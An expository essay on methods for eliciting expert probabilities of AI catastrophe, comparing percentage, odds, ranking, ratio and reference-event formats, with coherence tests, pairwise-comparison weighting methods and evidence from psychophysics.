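# Relative and absolute questions for eliciting expert probabilities of AI catastrophe

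## The question, the formats and what counts as a coherent answer

Expert elicitation means asking people who know a subject how probable they think some event is, and recording their answers in a form that others can use in calculations. Engineers have long relied on it for nuclear installations, where there is little experience with any one design. Researchers now use it for AI catastrophe, which covers outcomes such as human extinction through AI, a permanent loss of human control over the future, or an AI disaster above some death toll. No such event has happened, so there are no statistics like those a car insurer has on accidents, and researchers have to rely on expert judgment.

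In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest that ran for several months, asked participants for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) report in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the middle half of the AI experts' answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Much of that spread must be real disagreement about AI, but some could come from how the question was asked. O'Hagan, Buck and colleagues (2006), in *Uncertain Judgements*, a review of the field by statisticians and psychologists, concluded that people do not have ready-made probabilities in mind. They form a judgment when asked, and the context, including the answer format, affects it. In one survey of the public, which commenters discussed under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, switching from percentages to odds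 changed answers by nearly six orders of magnitude. Among AI researchers, rewording the extinction question changed the median by a factor of about two.

In direct (or absolute) elicitation, which most surveys use, experts give the probability of an event as a number, without comparing it with another event. In relative elicitation, they judge how the event's probability compares with another's. *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks* (Renooij, 2001), a survey of elicitation methods, reports that experts tend to dislike writing down numbers because numbers suggest an accuracy they don't feel they have. That is one reason to try comparisons, but whether comparisons also give more coherent answers depends on the judgments each format requires.

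### One expert, five questions

Suppose an interviewer wants one expert's view on whether AI will cause human extinction before 2100, and puts the question in five ways.

When asked for a percentage, the expert answers 2%. This is an absolute probability that anyone can use directly in a calculation. The format works less well for very small probabilities, because an expert who thinks in whole percentages has no option between 0% and 1%.

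In the 1-in-X format, experts give the number X in "a 1-in-X chance", and the same expert answers 1 in 50. This equals 2%, but the format changes which probabilities are easy to write. A chance as small as one in a million needs no decimal point, while anything between 50% and certainty does (70% is about 1 in 1.43).

The expert next answers a paired comparison: which is more probable before 2100, human extinction through AI or a nuclear war that kills at least a tenth of humanity? The expert picks the nuclear war. This answer only ranks the two events. An expert who puts the nuclear war at 8% and extinction through AI at 2% would give the same answer as one who puts them at 0.008% and 0.002%.

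In a ratio judgment, the expert also says how many times as probable one event is as the other, here that the nuclear war is four times as probable as AI extinction. The ratio doesn't give either probability, so a reader who puts the nuclear war at 8% can infer 2% for AI extinction, and a reader who puts it at 0.4% can infer 0.1%. Decision analysts also have a verbal version. In the analytical hierarchy process, which Renooij describes, the expert scores every pair of events from 1 ("equally likely") to 9 ("absolutely more likely"). This is laborious, since 100 events make 4,950 pairs, and many pairs are too far apart for an expert to compare sensibly.

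Finally, the interviewer offers reference events with known or agreed probabilities and asks where AI extinction falls among them. Using dice, the expert calls it less probable than throwing a double six (1 in 36, or 2.8%) and more probable than throwing three sixes (1 in 216, or 0.46%). This comparison does indicate an absolute probability, though only as a range, because the probabilities of the dice throws are known. More reference events between these two would narrow the range.

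With a probability wheel, the interviewer gradually enlarges or shrinks a red sector until the expert judges "the pointer lands on red" to be exactly as probable as the event. This doesn't work for rare events because people can't tell very small sectors apart, and a chance of 0.01% would be a sector of only 0.036 degrees. Gambles elicit probabilities using prizes instead, but Renooij notes that they can strike experts as unethical, as when one wins a holiday if a patient dies. Gambles on human extinction have the additional problem that no one could collect the prize if it happened.

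Real hazards can also serve as reference events, with some care about who faces the hazard. O'Hagan and colleagues put the chance of dying on the road in the next twelve months at about 1 in 20,000 for someone known only to live in England. If we also specify the person's age, sex, car and mileage, soon nobody else has the same characteristics and there is no data to count. The probability is then a personal one, a degree of belief, as is every answer about AI catastrophe. Dice help because experts can compare the event with a throw. An expert should say one-sixth if the event seems exactly as believable as throwing a six.

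### Tests that need no outcome

Coherence is the agreement of a set of judgments with the rules of probability and with one another. Nobody has to wait and see what happens in order to check it. *JevBench* (2026), a paper on testing AI decision models, relies on the same advantage, since measures of accuracy need correct answers and coherence tests do not. A survey of experts can apply these five:

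- **A wider event is at least as probable as a narrower one inside it.** Extinction through AI is one way for AI to kill at least a tenth of humanity. An expert who gives 3% to the extinction and 2% to the wider disaster fails.
- **Outcomes that exclude one another and cover every possibility sum to 100%.** An expert gives 8% to an AI catastrophe coming first, 7% to some other catastrophe coming first and 90% to no catastrophe. The total is 105%.
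- **A longer period is at least as risky as a shorter one.** Extinction through AI gets 4% by 2050 and 3% by 2100.
- **Ratios multiply.** If A is twice as probable as B, and B three times as probable as C, then A is six times as probable as C. An expert who accepts the first two and then says ten fails.
- **Equivalent wordings get the same answer.** Someone writes 5% when the form asks for a percentage and 1 in 200, which is 0.5%, when it asks for X.

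The test on periods is a case of the test on wider events, because anything that happens by 2050 has also happened by 2100. Fluri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied a version of it to AI forecasters by asking how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by a given year, a number that cannot fall as the year gets later. A failure of the last test is a framing effect, meaning that the answer changes with the wording or format although the question is logically the same.

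Educated people often fail these tests. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978), written by a statistician, a psychologist of judgment and a decision analyst, gives an example in which one of the three assessed what another would eventually die of. The assessor gave heart failure 33%, cancer 27%, other disease 23% and unnatural causes 12%, which adds up to 95% instead of 100%. Assuming a natural death, the assessor then gave heart failure 41% and cancer 31%. Both are natural causes, so the ratio between their probabilities should have stayed the same, but it rose from 1.22 to 1.32.

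If a set of probabilities is incoherent, at least one of them is wrong, but the test does not identify which. A set may be coherent only because it had few opportunities for contradiction. A single percentage, for example, cannot be incoherent. Paired comparisons can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A) or rank a narrow event above a wider one that includes it, but they cannot sum to 105%, because they contain no numbers. A study that finds fewer violations among comparisons than among percentages therefore has to show that both formats had similar opportunities for violations.

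### What a coherent expert can still get wrong

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. In Lindley and colleagues' example, it should rain on about two-thirds of the days that a meteorologist gives a 2/3 chance of rain.

Coherent probabilities can still be far from the actual frequencies. Suppose an engineer looks after 10,000 similar dams and puts each dam's yearly chance of failure at 0.5% from overflow, 0.3% from erosion and 0.2% from earthquakes, counting only the first cause of any failure. That makes a 1% chance of failure and a 99% chance that the dam stands. But year after year, about ten dams fail instead of the expected hundred, five from overflow, three from erosion and two from earthquakes. The engineer compared the causes correctly, but every failure probability was ten times too high. None of the five tests could have caught the error,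 because multiplying a set of small probabilities by ten preserves their order and ratios, and the total is still 100% as long as the probability of "no failure" falls to match.

Someone who ranks the ways AI might cause a catastrophe could make the same mistake, without anything like dams to count. The expert's own confidence does not settle whether the answer is right. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) showed that a coherent forecaster expects to be well calibrated. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) found that this always holds when the forecaster learns the outcome of each earlier event before judging the next, but only under further conditions when the forecaster does not. Experts on AI catastrophe have no such feedback, and any expectation of being right is itself part of the belief being examined.

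Repeatability, a separate property, means that an expert would give the same answer next month if nothing relevant had changed. It is hard to measure because people remember their first answer, so the second is not independent of it. An expert's answers can also be repeatable but incoherent, for example if the expert always gives 3% to extinction and 2% to the wider disaster that includes it. Fluri and colleagues use "consistency" to mean coherence, whereas Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, use it to mean giving similar judgments to comparable cases.

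Agreement is a property of a group of experts, and experts who are each coherent can still give different probabilities. It can be worth measuring agreement separately for each kind of judgment. *Probability Assessments from Multiple Experts* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2010) compared one Dutch expert's probabilities with those of 38 others, for a model intended for use across Europe, and concluded that qualitative information was more robust. This gives some support for asking experts for comparisons, though a judgment that is robust across experts can still be wrong, since experts who read the same literature can share an error.

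### Why one event gives no score

The meteorologist's forecasts can be tested because there are many rainy and dry days to compare them with. A single forecast of 2/3 can't be tested this way, because rain would be compatible with 2/3, but also with 1/3 or 95%.

Forecasts of AI extinction are even harder to score. Suppose humanity survives to 2100. An expert who put the chance of extinction by then at 1% gave survival a 99% chance, and an expert who said 10% gave it 90%. The outcome favours the first expert by 99 to 90, or 1.1 to 1, which is almost no evidence. The evidence is even weaker between experts who said 1% and 0.1%. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. A smaller catastrophe would leave people to score them, but they would have only one event to work with.

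Narayanan and Kapoor argue that success on other questions is little reason to trust an expert's probability for a rare event, because overestimating rare events barely affects an ordinary track record. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one of them never gives a probability below 1%. The true probabilities in their example are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the flaw affects only one question in a hundred, and even there it worsens the forecaster's score only slightly. A 95% chance of seeing the better forecaster ahead would require on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared error, it would require about a trillion.

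Those figures depend heavily on the set-up, in which the two forecasters answer different questions and few of the questions concern rare events. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. So it is possible in principle to test skill at small probabilities. The remaining objection is that skill at judging rare floods or bankruptcies may not carry over to AI catastrophe, which resembles neither.

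The tournament's organisers are attempting an indirect check of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that domain experts and superforecasters (people with proven forecasting records) were about equally accurate overall. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute says it still hopes to learn from questions that resolve by 2030 whether accuracy over a few years is associated with any particular view of long-run risk.

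### Log-odds and the size of an error

Small probabilities are hard to tell apart on a percentage scale. If the scale is printed ten centimetres long, 0.01% lies a hundredth of a millimetre from zero. Log-odds spread small probabilities out. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. With base-10 logarithms, a probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, and each unit below zero divides the odds by ten.

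| Probability | As 1 in X | Log-odds (base 10) | Rise in log-odds from one extra percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 | −0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | −2.00 | 0.31 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | −3.00 | 1.05 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | −4.00 | 2.01 |
| 0.001% | 1 in 100,000 | −5.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.0001% | 1 in 1,000,000 | −6.00 | 4.00 |

An error of one percentage point matters more when the true probability is small. An expert who says 51% and should have said 50% has overstated the risk by only 2%, while one who says 1.01% and should have said 0.01% has overstated it about a hundredfold. In a world of eight billion people, each error adds 80 million expected deaths. The first raises the total from 4 billion to 4.08 billion, and it is hard to think of a decision this would change. The second raises it from 800,000 to nearly 81 million, enough to move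 a hazard from the bottom of a government's list to near the top.

Coherence tests have the same problem, because an expert who answers 0.01% to one wording and 0.5% to another has changed the answer fiftyfold but by less than half a percentage point. *Beyond Calibration* (2026), which tests whether an AI model's probabilities obey the axioms, warns that answers near 0 or 1 leave little room for visible violations, so a more confident system looks more coherent. One remedy is to scale the gap. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) adds the answers for an event and its opposite, then divides the difference between that total and 100% by the square root of the sum of each answer's p(1−p), plus a small constant. Answers of 50% and 51% total 101%, as do answers of 1% and 100%, but without the constant the second pair scores seven times worse.

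Renooij suggests odds or log-odds as an answer format for rare events, but cautions that people think of the probability scale as linear. A ratio judgment can be read as a distance on the log-odds scale, without the question mentioning logarithms. When both events are rare and one is judged "ten times as probable" as the other, they are almost exactly one unit apart in base-10 log-odds, wherever they lie on the scale.

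## What comparisons can and cannot determine mathematically

If we know only that two rare events are one unit apart in log-odds, we can't tell where on the scale they lie. A ranking gives even less information, because it contains no distances. In 1931 the statistician Bruno de Finetti asked what rules a ranking of events must follow for numbers to represent it. Later work on his question shows fairly precisely what an interviewer can recover from an expert's comparisons.

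### Rankings that fit no probabilities, and rankings that fit too many

Konek, in *Comparative Probabilities*, lists de Finetti's five rules for judgments of the form "A is at least as probable as B":

- A certain event is more probable than an impossible one.
- No event is less probable than an impossible one.
- If A is at least as probable as B, and B as C, then A is at least as probable as C.
- Of any two events, one is at least as probable as the other.
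- Adding the same separate outcome to two events does not change their order.

Under the last rule, an expert who thinks the century's first great disaster is more likely to come from AI than from nuclear war must also think it more likely to come from AI or a pandemic than from nuclear war or a pandemic. The second and last rules together imply that a wider event is at least as probable as a narrower one inside it.

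Real experts have more reason to reject the fourth rule than any of the others. Konek points out that people often have no opinion about which of two things is more plausible, for instance whether copper or nickel is more likely to pass a certain price by a certain year. An AI researcher asked to compare AI catastrophe with a supervolcano eruption may also have no opinion, and a forced choice would then record a view that the researcher doesn't hold.

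All probabilities obey these rules. De Finetti conjectured that every ranking that obeys them fits some set of probabilities. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg disproved this in 1959 with a ranking of the events that can be formed from five outcomes.

Such a ranking is easy to build. Suppose exactly one of the outcomes a, b, c, d and e will happen, and give them provisional weights of 3, 6, 4, 7 and 8. Rank every combination by its total weight. Four pairs of combinations with no outcome in common are tied, and the expert breaks the ties as in Konek's version of the example:

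- d above {a, c} (7 each)
- {b, c} above {a, d} (10 each)
- {a, e} above {c, d} (11 each)
- {a, c, d} above {b, e} (14 each)

Each remaining tie comes from adding the same outcome to both sides of one of these pairs, and the expert breaks it the same way as that pair. The finished ranking obeys all five rules. But if probabilities matched this ranking, adding the first three lines would give p(a) + p(b) + p(c) + p(d) + p(e) > 2p(a) + 2p(c) + 2p(d). Subtracting p(a) + p(c) + p(d) from both sides leaves p(b) + p(e) > p(a) + p(c) + p(d), which contradicts the fourth line.

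An expert with this ranking would accept a set of trades that is certain to lose money. Suppose the expert holds four tickets, on {a, c}, {a, d}, {c, d} and {b, e}, that each pay a dollar if their event happens. The expert would pay a cent to swap each one for a ticket on the event that ranks higher. The old and new sets of tickets both cover a, c and d twice and b and e once, so they pay the same amount whatever happens, and the expert ends up four cents poorer.

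The logician Dana Scott used this idea to repair de Finetti's rules in 1964. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (van Eijck and Renne, 2014) explains his condition, which applies when events are paired across two lists and each outcome appears in as many events in one list as in the other. If an expert ranks every event in one list at least as high as its partner, the expert may not rank any of them strictly higher. When this condition replaces the third and fifth rules, every ranking over a finite number of outcomes that obeys the rules fits some set of probabilities.

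This failure is unlikely to affect a survey on AI risk, because it requires comparisons between combinations such as "a or c or d", and surveys mostly ask about single hazards. If each hazard could be the only one to happen, any ranking of them without circles fits some set of probabilities. According to *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011), the failure also cannot occur with fewer than five outcomes. With five, some probabilities always come close, turning some of the expert's strict preferences into ties, as the weights above do. With six, there may be no such probabilities.

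A ranking of outcomes usually doesn't determine their probabilities, because many different sets of numbers fit it. Elliott's *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* gives an example with three outcomes, which could be "no catastrophe this century", "a catastrophe from another cause comes first" and "an AI catastrophe comes first". Suppose the expert thinks no catastrophe is more probable than the other two together, and that another cause is more probable than AI. Those judgments fit a probability of 24% for AI as well as one in a billion. Even if the expert also gives "no catastrophe" a probability of two-thirds, the probability for AI could be anything below one-sixth.

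### How an urn turns a ranking into numbers

More comparisons narrow the range of possible probabilities, most efficiently if the other events split the possibilities into equally probable parts. The mathematician Bernard Koopman assumed in 1940 that one can split the possibilities into any number of equally probable events. Leonard Savage assumed in 1954 that if A is more probable than B, one can split the possibilities so finely that adding any single piece to B still leaves A more probable. Under either assumption, only one set of probabilities is consistent with all the comparisons.

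An urn of identical numbered balls supplies the equal parts. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) describes the general procedure, which is to find the largest number of parts that are together less probable than the event and divide it by the total number of parts. Suppose the urn holds 1,000 balls, and the expert thinks AI extinction by 2100 is more probable than drawing one of 19 marked balls but not more probable than drawing one of 20. The estimate is then 1.9%, and an urn of 10,000 balls would give the next digit. The statistician Morris DeGroot and the decision analyst Howard Raiffa both used reference devices of this kind in their textbooks.

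If the expert's probability lies between 1 in 10 and 1 in a million, the interviewer can repeatedly halve that range instead of going through the balls one by one. The first comparison is near the middle on a logarithmic scale, at about 1 in 3,200, and each answer halves the remaining range on that scale. Four comparisons narrow the range from five orders of magnitude to a factor of about two.

Elliott shows that comparing outcomes with one another is sometimes enough to determine their probabilities, because the outcomes divide into equally probable parts. If one outcome is exactly as probable as all the others together, its probability is 1/2. If a second is as probable as all those that remain, its probability is 1/4, and if two equally probable outcomes make up the rest, each has a probability of 1/8. Catastrophes are unlikely to divide this evenly, so an interviewer uses equally probable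 draws from an urn for comparison.

Asking an expert only which of two events is more probable can yield an absolute probability if one event is a draw from an urn, because each ball is equally likely to be drawn and the probabilities add up to 1. An expert who thinks AI extinction is more probable than drawing one of 20 marked balls from an urn of 1,000 puts its probability above 2%. A comparison with nuclear war would only rank the two risks, because the probability of nuclear war is also unknown. The urn method assumes that the expert can intuitively distinguish one marked ball in 1,000 from one in 10,000.

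### Ratios among three catastrophes

Ratio judgments show how many times more likely one event is than another, as well as which is more likely. An expert might compare three events: an AI disaster, a nuclear war and a pandemic, each killing at least a tenth of humanity before 2100. Only the first to happen counts, so the events are mutually exclusive. The death toll and the deadline must be the same for all three. Otherwise, a ratio between extinction through AI and a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, for example, would mix a judgment about causes with one about severity.

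An expert might judge an AI catastrophe four times as probable as the pandemic, nuclear war twice as probable as the pandemic, and an AI catastrophe three times as probable as nuclear war. The first two answers imply that an AI catastrophe is twice as probable as nuclear war, not three times. As *On Orthogonal Projections on the Space of Consistent Pairwise Comparisons Matrices* (2020) notes of a similar case, any or all of the answers could be off. Perhaps the 3 should be 2, or the 4 should be 6.

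The usual approach is to write the answers as a matrix and find the weights that best fit all of them. Each cell holds the ratio of the row event's probability to the column event's, so cells mirrored across the diagonal are reciprocals.

| | AI | Nuclear war | Pandemic | Geometric mean of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2.29 |
| Nuclear war | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.87 |
| Pandemic | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.50 |

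The geometric mean of a row of three numbers is the cube root of their product. For AI this is the cube root of 12, or 2.29, and for nuclear war it is the cube root of 2/3, or 0.87. Their ratio makes AI about 2.6 times as probable as nuclear war, which is between the expert's direct answer of 3 and the implied answer of 2. AI is also 4.6 times as probable as the pandemic, and nuclear war is 1.7 times as probable as the pandemic. The expert's answers were inconsistent by a factor of 1.5, and the method spreads this equally across them by changing each by a factor of about 1.14, the cube root of 1.5.

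Crawford and Williams (1985), in *The Analysis of Subjective Judgment Matrices*, showed that these weights minimise the squared differences between the logarithms of the judged and fitted ratios. If the expert's errors are independent and each multiplies the true ratio by a lognormally distributed factor, these weights are also the statistically best estimate. Least squares also works when some comparisons are missing, so an interviewer with 100 events doesn't have to ask about every pair.

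Saaty (1977), in *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures*, proposed a different solution, which became the standard one in the analytic hierarchy process. Suppose the true weights are w₁, w₂ and w₃. If all ratios are exact, multiplying each entry in a row by the weight of its column event returns the weight of the row event every time, so a row of n entries adds up to n times that weight. With inexact ratios this no longer works for every row, but there is always a set of positive weights for which each row adds up to the same multiple, λ, of its own weight:

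aᵢ₁w₁ + aᵢ₂w₂ + … + aᵢₙwₙ = λwᵢ

Here aᵢⱼ is the judged ratio of event i to event j, the weights form the matrix's principal eigenvector, and λ is its largest eigenvalue. Crawford and Williams proved that with three events the eigenvector and the geometric means give the same weights, so AI's weight is again about 2.6 times that of nuclear war.

With four or more events, the eigenvector and geometric means can give different solutions, and the eigenvector's ranking can depend on whether the interviewer asks how many times *more* or how many times *less* probable one event is than another. Bozóki and Csató (2026), in *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method*, give an example with five items in which recording the same judgments the other way round changes which item ranks first. One item leads by 39.0 to 36.6 in one direction, and another leads by 40.6 to 36.4 in the other. Geometric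 means give the same ranking either way. They also did at least as well as the eigenvector in nearly all of Crawford and Williams's simulations. The methods differed little when errors were small, but with ten items and large lognormal errors, geometric means came closer to the true scale in 76% of trials. I see little reason to prefer the eigenvector for probabilities.

### Measuring the inconsistency

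If the ratios are perfectly consistent, λ equals the number of events, n; otherwise it is larger. Saaty's index of inconsistency is (λ − n)/(n − 1). In the example λ is 3.018, so the index is 0.009. For comparison, Saaty filled matrices with random ratios between 1/9 and 9 and found an average index of 0.416 for three items. The expert's index is 2% of that average, and users of the method conventionally tolerate up to 10%.

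That limit is generous. If the expert had called AI 4.7 times as probable as nuclear war while the other two answers still implied a ratio of 2, the matrix would have passed. Crawford and Williams's measure is easier to interpret because it estimates the size of a typical error from the gaps between the judged and fitted ratios. Here the typical error is a factor of about 1.26 per judgment, though an estimate from a single inconsistency is very rough.

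Comparing every pair among n events gives (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 independent checks on whether the ratios are consistent, which is one check for three events and 36 for ten. An interviewer could save time by linking ten events in a chain with nine comparisons, which would determine every ratio but leave no checks. Percentages allow no checks either, because ratios calculated from them always multiply correctly. Since an expert who gives percentages cannot fail this test, failing it does not show that ratio judgments are worse. Passing it does not show that they are accurate either, as Saaty warned.

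### What repeated choices measure

An interviewer can also ask only which of two events is more probable, put the question to many experts or to one expert many times, and count the answers. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model for such counts in 1927. Whenever someone considers event i, the impression of how probable it is lands somewhere around a scale value sᵢ, with normally distributed scatter, and the person picks whichever event makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the impressions are independent and their scatter has the same standard deviation σ for every event, then

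P(i chosen over j) = Φ((sᵢ − sⱼ)/(σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model with simpler algebra in 1952. It gives each event a positive strength π, and

P(i chosen over j) = πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ).

Suppose 75% of answers favour AI over nuclear war. AI then has three times the strength of nuclear war in the Bradley-Terry model, and the two are 0.95σ apart in Thurstone's model.

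If experts choose AI over another hazard 75% of the time, the ratio of strengths is 3. This ratio measures how consistently they chose AI, not how many times more probable they think it is. If people can bet on drawing a red ball from one of two urns of 100 balls, one with 17 red balls and the other with 16, practically everyone will choose the urn with 17. The ratio of strengths then approaches infinity, although the ratio of probabilities is only 1.06. Conversely, experts who disagree widely could split 75 to 25 over two hazards whose probabilities differ a hundredfold. If each expert answers once, the 75% is the share who rank AI higher.

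The strengths estimated from comparisons would be proportional to probabilities if people chose hazards in proportion to their probabilities. They would then pick a hazard that is three times as probable as another in three out of four comparisons. But someone who knows that it is three times as probable should pick it every time.

A more plausible assumption is that scale values rise in a straight line with the logarithm of probability, and that the scatter is the same for all events:

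log p = α + βs

This leaves two unknown constants, and finding them requires two events of known probability. Suppose throwing three sixes (1 in 216) has a scale value of 0 and throwing a double six (1 in 36) has a value of 1. Each unit then multiplies the probability by six. An event at 0.5 has a probability of about 1.1%, and one at −1 has a probability of 1 in 1,296, or about 0.08%. The second figure is less secure because it assumes the straight line continues beyond the two dice throws. Analysts of human error in nuclear plants have similarly used events of known probability to convert paired comparisons into probabilities.

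### What fixes the level

Ratio judgments need only one known event, but they do need it. The expert in the example has still not given a probability for anything. Setting nuclear war at different levels gives these results:

| Nuclear war | AI | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 5.7% |
| 1% | 2.6% | 0.57% |
| 0.1% | 0.26% | 0.057% |

Every row fits the expert's ratios equally well. The ratios set no minimum above zero for the probability of AI catastrophe, but they limit it to at most 62.5%, because the three events exclude one another and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%.

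An error in the anchor changes every probability derived from it by the same factor. If the true probability of nuclear war is a third of the figure used, the estimates for AI and the pandemic are also three times too high. Checking the ratios cannot detect this error. The expert's inconsistency matters little by comparison. With nuclear war at 1%, using the direct ratio of 3 instead of the implied 2 raises the estimate for AI from 2% to 3%, while a tenfold error in the anchor moves it from 2.6% to 26% or 0.26%.

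The choice of anchor matters even if its value is exactly right, because the ratios contain errors too. Saaty tested the eigenvector method on the distances of six cities from Philadelphia, which someone had compared in pairs from experience of air travel. The weights were fairly close to the true proportions, with Tokyo at 0.397 instead of 0.361, London at 0.164 instead of 0.177 and Montreal at 0.027 instead of 0.019. If the weights are converted to miles using Montreal's true distance of 400 miles as the anchor, Tokyo is about 5,900 miles away, but using London's 3,658 miles puts it about 8,900 miles away. The true distance in Saaty's table is 7,449 miles. Using several anchors would at least reveal such discrepancies.

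An anchor supplied by the interviewer also changes how much experts seem to agree. Suppose one expert privately gives AI catastrophe 2% and nuclear war 1%, and another gives them 0.2% and 0.1%. Both say AI catastrophe is twice as probable, so if the interviewer sets nuclear war at 1%, both end up at 2% for AI and their tenfold disagreement disappears. But two experts who agree on 2% for AI, and give nuclear war 1% and 0.1%, would give ratios of 2 and 20 and end up at 2% and 20%. If opinions on the two events vary equally on a logarithmic scale, ratios reduce the spread of AI estimates only when the correlation between those opinions is above one half.

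Comparisons can also yield probabilities without a known event if they cover a complete list of outcomes, because those probabilities must add up to 100%. *An eigenvalue method of obtaining subjective probabilities* (Yager, 1979) applies the eigenvector method to a matrix of compared probabilities and uses the resulting weights as the probabilities. This requires a complete list. In the example, the weights scaled to add up to 100% are about 62.5% for AI, 23.8% for nuclear war and 13.6% for the pandemic. Treating them as probabilities would mean it is certain that one of the three disasters will happen.

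So the list needs a fourth entry, "none of these", and the resulting probabilities depend almost entirely on how the expert compares it with the others. If the fitted ratios among the disasters stay the same and "none" is 10 times as probable as AI, the probability of AI is 8.6%. It falls to 0.98% if "none" is 100 times as probable, and to 0.1% if it is 1,000 times as probable.

Saaty's scale from 1 to 9 can't express such ratios. If an expert gives "none" the maximum of 9 against each of the three disasters, the geometric-mean method produces a 15% probability of an AI disaster, however small the expert believes the risk to be. To compare things of very different sizes, Saaty proposed inserting others of intermediate size and comparing neighbours. Spanning a factor of 10,000 in steps of at most 9 takes five comparisons, and if each is 20% too high, the result is 2.5 times what it should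 be.

Comparing AI catastrophe with "none of these" is close to comparing it with its complement, no AI catastrophe. If an expert says that no catastrophe is 49 times as probable as a catastrophe, the expert's probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 50, or 2%. But 49 to 1 is the odds against a catastrophe, so the expert has answered the direct question in different units and still had to judge how small a small probability is. Asking only which of the two is more probable avoids that difficulty but reveals very little, since an expert whose probability is 40% and one whose probability is one in a billion would give the same answer.

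If a reference event has a known probability, the expert doesn't have to compare an event with its complement, because someone has already done this for the reference event by counting throws of a die or years with and without a flood. There is nothing to count for AI catastrophe, so the expert has to judge how small its probability is relative to certainty, either directly or through a series of reference events.

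## What psychophysics found about ratio and absolute judgments

Psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli, has the longest record of experiments on how well people make relative and absolute judgments. Its researchers have asked listeners to name the level of a single tone, to say which of two tones is louder, and to say how many times louder it is. These tasks roughly match direct elicitation, paired comparison and ratio judgment, and researchers can check the answers with a sound-level meter.

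### Naming a level and hearing a difference

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviewed experiments in which people identified stimuli one at a time. In one, listeners heard tones between 100 and 8,000 cycles per second, gave each a number and were then told the correct number. They never made mistakes with two or three different tones and rarely did with four, but they often did with five or more. The information in their answers levelled off at about 2.5 bits, equivalent to identifying six tones without error. The limit was about five levels for loudness between 15 and 110 decibels and about four for the saltiness of water.

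People judge stimuli far better when they can compare them. Most listeners can tell which of two successive tones is louder when they differ by about one decibel. The range from 15 to 110 decibels therefore contains nearly a hundred audible steps, but people can identify only about five levels when they hear each tone alone.

Spreading the tones further apart hardly helps people identify them. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) describes an experiment in which tones spaced over 363 to 652 Hz were almost as hard to identify as tones spaced over 420 to 563 Hz. In another, listeners told two neighbouring tones apart almost perfectly when those were the only two, but much less well when they belonged to a larger set. Listeners can therefore hear the difference, and the difficulty seems to arise when they turn what they hear into a label.

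A finer answer scale doesn't help much either. In an experiment that Miller reports, people judged the position of a pointer between two marks. Some could answer with any number from 0 to 100, and others could use only the positions that actually occurred. Both groups' answers conveyed about 3.25 bits, enough to distinguish roughly ten positions. Experts may likewise not be able to distinguish all 101 levels of probability on a whole-number percentage scale.

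The limit applies only to stimuli that differ in a single respect. When tones varied in six ways at once, including pitch, loudness and duration, listeners could identify about 150 of them, and people recognise hundreds of faces. AI experts can likewise easily tell a nuclear war from a pandemic. But to give each a probability, they have to place both on a single dimension, and people do that kind of task badly when they judge one item at a time.

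This is the best evidence from psychophysics for relative questions, but it covers only judgments of which of two things is greater, not judgments of how much greater.

### Magnitude estimation and the power law

Gustav Fechner, who founded psychophysics in 1860, inferred the strength of a sensation from how well people could tell stimuli apart. He assumed that every just-noticeable difference adds an equal step of sensation. Since a just-noticeable difference is roughly a fixed percentage of the stimulus's intensity, his assumption implies that sensation grows with the logarithm of intensity.

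In the 1950s the psychologist S. S. Stevens began asking people directly. In magnitude estimation, an experimenter might play a tone and call its loudness 10. If the next tone sounds twice as loud, the listener answers 20, and if it sounds half as loud, 5. Stevens found that the average answers followed a power law:

ψ = kIᵃ

Here ψ is the number the observer gives, I is the physical intensity, k depends on the unit, and the exponent a depends on the sense. For loudness the exponent is about 0.3, so ten times the intensity (10 decibels more) sounds about twice as loud. For length it is close to 1, so a line twice as long looks about twice as long. For electric shock Stevens found an exponent of about 3.5, so doubling the current makes the shock feel about eleven times as strong.

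Category ratings give a different picture of the same stimuli. If listeners rate loudness from 1 to 7 instead of choosing numbers in proportion, their ratings rise steeply among the soft tones and flatten among the loud ones when plotted against magnitude estimates. In an idealised case the two sets of answers would look like this:

| Tone | Intensity (softest = 1) | Magnitude estimate (softest = 1) | Category rating |
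|---|---|---|---|
| 50 dB | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 dB | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 70 dB | 100 | 4 | 5 |
| 80 dB | 1,000 | 8 | 7 |

Actual ratings usually curve less than this, but even a mild curve means that the two sets of answers give different relative sizes for the same differences in loudness. The step from 70 to 80 decibels is four times as large as the step from 50 to 60 in the magnitude estimates, but the same size in the ratings. At most one of the two sets can accurately reflect how loud the tones sound.

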